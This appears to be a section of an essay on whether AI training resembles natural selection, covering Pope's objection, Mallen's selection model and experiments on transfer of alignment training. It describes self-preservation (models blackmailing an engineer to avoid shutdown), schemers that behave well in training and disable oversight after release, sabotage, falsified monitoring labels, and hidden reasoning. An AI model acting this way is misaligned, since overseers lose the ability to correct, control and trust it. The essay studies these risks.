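The policy in the running example consists of three logits. Training can raise Y's logit until the policy almost always chooses Y, the action with the highest reward. None of the three numbers represents reward, and the policy doesn't aim at anything. The same holds for a learner that follows the replicator equation exactly. So a system can become very good at earning reward without representing it, and the equations don't determine whether a more capable system will represent it.

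The shared equations start from a list of types and describe how their shares change, so they also don't determine how a disposition is built. In a language model, the list comes mostly from earlier training on human text, which has no obvious counterpart in human evolution.

The shared equations therefore don't prove that training will repeat evolution's outcome. In the policy-mixture experiment, the same update rule selected either of two opposite personas, depending on which questions earned reward. Even if the rule had matched the replicator equation exactly, the outcome would still have depended on which questions were rewarded.

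But showing that the equations fail doesn't prove that a model is safe either. AdamW, clipping and shared weights all break the match with selection. They change which dispositions training strengthens and how fast, but they don't let a grader detect a difference that never shows up in a response. Similarly, even if real evolution violates every condition under which mutation and selection follow the gradient on average, a model could still learn to pass tests instead of helping users.

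### Was evolution training people, or designing the training?

The best-known objection to the third premise is that evolution and AI training have different structures, as Pope (2023) argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. This objection has little to do with equations. The sharp left turn is a predicted moment when an AI's abilities suddenly extend to many new domains but its alignment does not. *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* quotes a well-known statement of the idea, which uses human evolution as its central analogy.

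Pope describes evolution as working on two levels. Selection changes genomes slightly once per generation, and each genome sets up a brain that learns for a lifetime. At two updates per second over 20 years, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates for every one that evolution makes, but nearly everything it learned is lost when the animal dies. Human culture passes some of that learning on. Pope estimates that even if only one part in 10,000 survives each generation, culture accumulates information about 100,000 times faster than genes do. He argues that this explains the sudden growth of human abilities, and that AI developers have no similar speedup available because they already put most of their computation into training one large model directly.

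Pope applies the same reasoning to aims. Each person's brain today starts learning afresh, from modern inputs. Ancestral and modern humans are therefore separate training runs on different data, rather than one system that evolution trained on the savannah and then deployed in cities, so it is no surprise that they behave differently. A language model that misbehaves after release, by contrast, would be a single trained system meeting new inputs. Pope concludes that the human case gives no reason to expect extreme failures of that kind.

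He is right about the difference in structure, but "no evidence" goes too far. Each generation still inherits the brain's internal rewards, including the pleasure of sweetness, through the genome, and children now learn from them in conditions where those rewards no longer track reproduction. A reward signal that worked in one environment therefore misleads learners in another, and developers who reuse a grader on new kinds of task face a similar risk. In this version of the analogy, though, evolution corresponds to the people who choose the reward, not to gradient descent. The shared mathematics connects selection with the learning rule, so it doesn't support this version.

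Byrnes also regards evolution mostly as a search for a learning algorithm. In his answer to CuriousApe11, he contrasts this view with the school of thought of Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, which gives learning within a lifetime a smaller role. He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares are closer to that school, and that this explains some of the disagreement. Comparing selection with training is more reasonable if genes specify much of what adults want, because selection then shaped those wants fairly directly. Pope's objection is stronger if people acquire most of their wants by learning. The main disagreement is then about how human brains work, which equations for changing frequencies can't settle.

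In another reply in the same discussion, Charlie Steiner pointed out that future AI systems might do a lot of *meta-learning*, in which training produces a system that itself learns, and that evolution might then be the better analogy. Pope thought this unlikely, given the evidence in 2023. One well-known method had used 10 to 40 times as much computation on the inner learner as on the outer one, and later work got about the same performance with almost none of the inner computation. His objection is therefore partly a forecast about how developers will build AI, and it would weaken if systems did most of their learning after release.

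### One example and what it can prove

Many defenders of the analogy don't claim that training and evolution are the same process. In *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue, the pessimist grants that gradient descent and natural selection differ but denies that the differences affect the lesson. On the pessimist's view, evolution is the only known case in which an outer optimisation process produced a general intelligence, and that intelligence doesn't pursue what the process optimised for.

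This existence proof refutes the claim that optimising a system for something always makes the system aim at it. A single counterexample is enough, even if it doesn't obey the same equations as gradient descent. Byrnes accepts evolution as an example in this sense, and adds that anyone who finds it too contentious can use a different one. The three-logit policy would also work as a counterexample.

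An existence proof supports only the conclusion that training may go wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares make a stronger claim. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* summarises their book as arguing that alignment methods based on gradient descent are doomed. One past case can't establish how often training goes wrong, let alone that it always will. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, an essay by the AI company Mechanize, criticises the two writers for neither stating their premises clearly nor offering a theory that data could refute. This criticism counts against the prediction of doom, but much less against the conclusion that training may go wrong, which is easy to state and has testable versions.

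The selective breeding essay proposes comparing AI training to selective breeding instead of natural selection. Breeders, like developers, choose what to select for and can look at the results before continuing. The equations can't show which comparison is closer, because they apply to both kinds of selection.

Breeding doesn't remove the worry either. Farmers have bred cows to give much more milk, but no cow aims at a high yield. Breeders can select directly for temperament by keeping the calm animals, but how well this works depends on whether calmness in the barn predicts calmness elsewhere.

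### Predicting motivations from selection and priors

In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, the AI safety researcher Alex Mallen tries to make predictions from selection without relying on human evolution. He calls the computations that gain or lose influence in training *cognitive patterns*. To predict which of them will drive an AI's behavior after release, he combines selection with *implicit priors*, which cover everything else that makes some patterns more likely than others.

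His example is a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests passed plus a score from a reward model. To judge a possible motivation, one asks how far an AI pursuing it would cause its own reinforcement. Three kinds of motivation come out equally fit:

- *Fitness-seekers* want reward, or influence after release, for its own sake.
- *Schemers* want something else in the long run, such as power, and behave well in training because they need to get through it.
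- *Kludges* are mixtures of narrower drives, such as passing tests and pleasing the reward model, that together earn the maximum reward.

All three can behave identically in training. They then earn equal reward, so selection is neutral between these motivations, as it is between any equally rewarded dispositions. After release, a schemer might try to disable oversight, while a kludge might carry on as before. If disobeying instructions sometimes earns more reward, the motivation that the developers intended can earn less than all three.

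Which of the tied motivations is more likely then depends on priors. Simplicity may favour fitness-seekers and schemers, because one general aim can replace many specific drives. Almost any long-term goal can motivate scheming, which also favours schemers. Speed counts against them, because they need extra reasoning on every task to work out that good behaviour serves a distant goal. Earlier training on human text may favour the intended motivation. Mallen doesn't quantify these considerations, and they favour different motivations, so the model narrows the possibilities more than it predicts an outcome.

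He compares the procedure to Bayesian updating and warns against picking the option with the largest update. Suppose the intended motivation has a prior of 0.7 and a selection factor of 1, and reward-seeking has a prior of 0.05 and a factor of 4. Reward-seeking gains more, but the intended motivation is still 3.5 times as likely as reward-seeking. The comparison to Bayesian updating is only an analogy, since influences inside a network aren't probabilities.

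Mallen also notes that his definition of a motivation can describe any behaviour, since one can always posit a drive to do exactly what the AI did in each situation. The predictions therefore have to come from the priors and the assumptions about what causes reward that people add to the framework. The same point arises in the dispute over whether the Price equation is a tautology.

Developers also test models before release and change the training if they dislike what they find. This adds a second round of selection, which can work against the first. For example, developers can credibly offer an AI a high reward for doing something harmful. A pure reward-seeker accepts and so reveals its motive, but a schemer that wants to reach deployment has a reason to refuse. The test could therefore favour competent schemers if developers have no other way to spot them.

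Mallen later clarified that he thinks the model's most important omission is the effect of an AI's own reflection and deliberation, which might be the main cause of its motivations. He also gave more weight to culture. Much of what people want comes from cultural evolution, and he expects something similar in AI systems once they can stay coherent over long periods, remember what they have done and communicate with other copies. Motivations could then change after release, so the equations for training would describe only their starting point. AI systems would also come closer to having the lifetime learning and culture that Pope considers special to humans.

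### How far alignment training transfers

Experiments can test directly whether good behaviour in training carries over to other situations. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on several sets of written examples and measured how often it acted harmfully in *honeypots*, fictional scenarios designed to elicit harmful behaviour, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown.

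| Training examples | Size (million tokens) | Misaligned responses |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| AI declines the bait in similar scenarios | 30 | 15% |
| Same, with more reasoning about ethics | about 30 | 3% |
| Same, larger set | 85 | about 1% |
| AI advises a user who faces a dilemma | 3 | about 1% |

In every example behind the second and third rows, the AI declined to misbehave. Judged by actions alone, the two sets of examples are equivalent, yet one worked far better than the other. This doesn't contradict the equations, because they treat each whole response as its own type and the responses differed in their text. But the equations gave no reason to expect the explanations to affect behaviour in new scenarios so much.

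The advice examples were the least similar to the tests, because the user faced the dilemma and the AI only gave advice. They worked as well as 28 times as much text about honeypots, and the model trained on them also did best on a broader automated audit. Training on scenarios close to the tests reduced misbehaviour on the tests but didn't improve the audit results. The quality of the advice also mattered. The rate of misalignment rose to 19% when Kutasov and colleagues left out the step in which Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit its *constitution*, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act.

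In one experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs behaving well, without demonstrations of the behaviour, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In runs with a smaller model, the benefit of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

Kutasov and colleagues think the original problem arose because safety training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat, so in unfamiliar situations the model fell back on what it had learned from human text, including science fiction about dangerous AIs. As evidence, they found that Claude misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a different name. On this explanation, the starting distribution determined the model's behaviour wherever training had exerted no pressure, as one would expect from neutrality.

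They do not expect these methods to stop a model from learning to cheat on tasks that reward cheating. This is consistent with the other result that carries over from selection, that behaviour with above-average reward tends to spread whatever documents the model was trained on beforehand.

Narrower fixes can also work outside the conditions they were developed in. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods against ten known problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not optimised for, in audits with longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Researchers could already measure these failures, so they could tell whether a fix was working.

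Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the models' internals, gives a less encouraging account. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Anthropic has also published case studies of simulated settings in which models from several developers sabotaged code, helped with fraud or falsified the labels used to monitor other AIs. Because the models came from different companies, these cases don't show that the training in *Teaching Claude Why* failed, but they do show that good results on the blackmail tests leave many other situations unexamined.

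Gradient-based training produced both the wide and the narrow transfer, so the form of the update can't explain the difference. The data made a large difference in experiments by Kutasov and colleagues, who say they don't fully understand why. Behavioural tests can't distinguish between two dispositions that produce the same responses in every test. Reading a model's written reasoning helps only if it includes the reasoning that matters, and Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. His team is therefore putting more of its effort into methods that inspect a model's internal activations directly.
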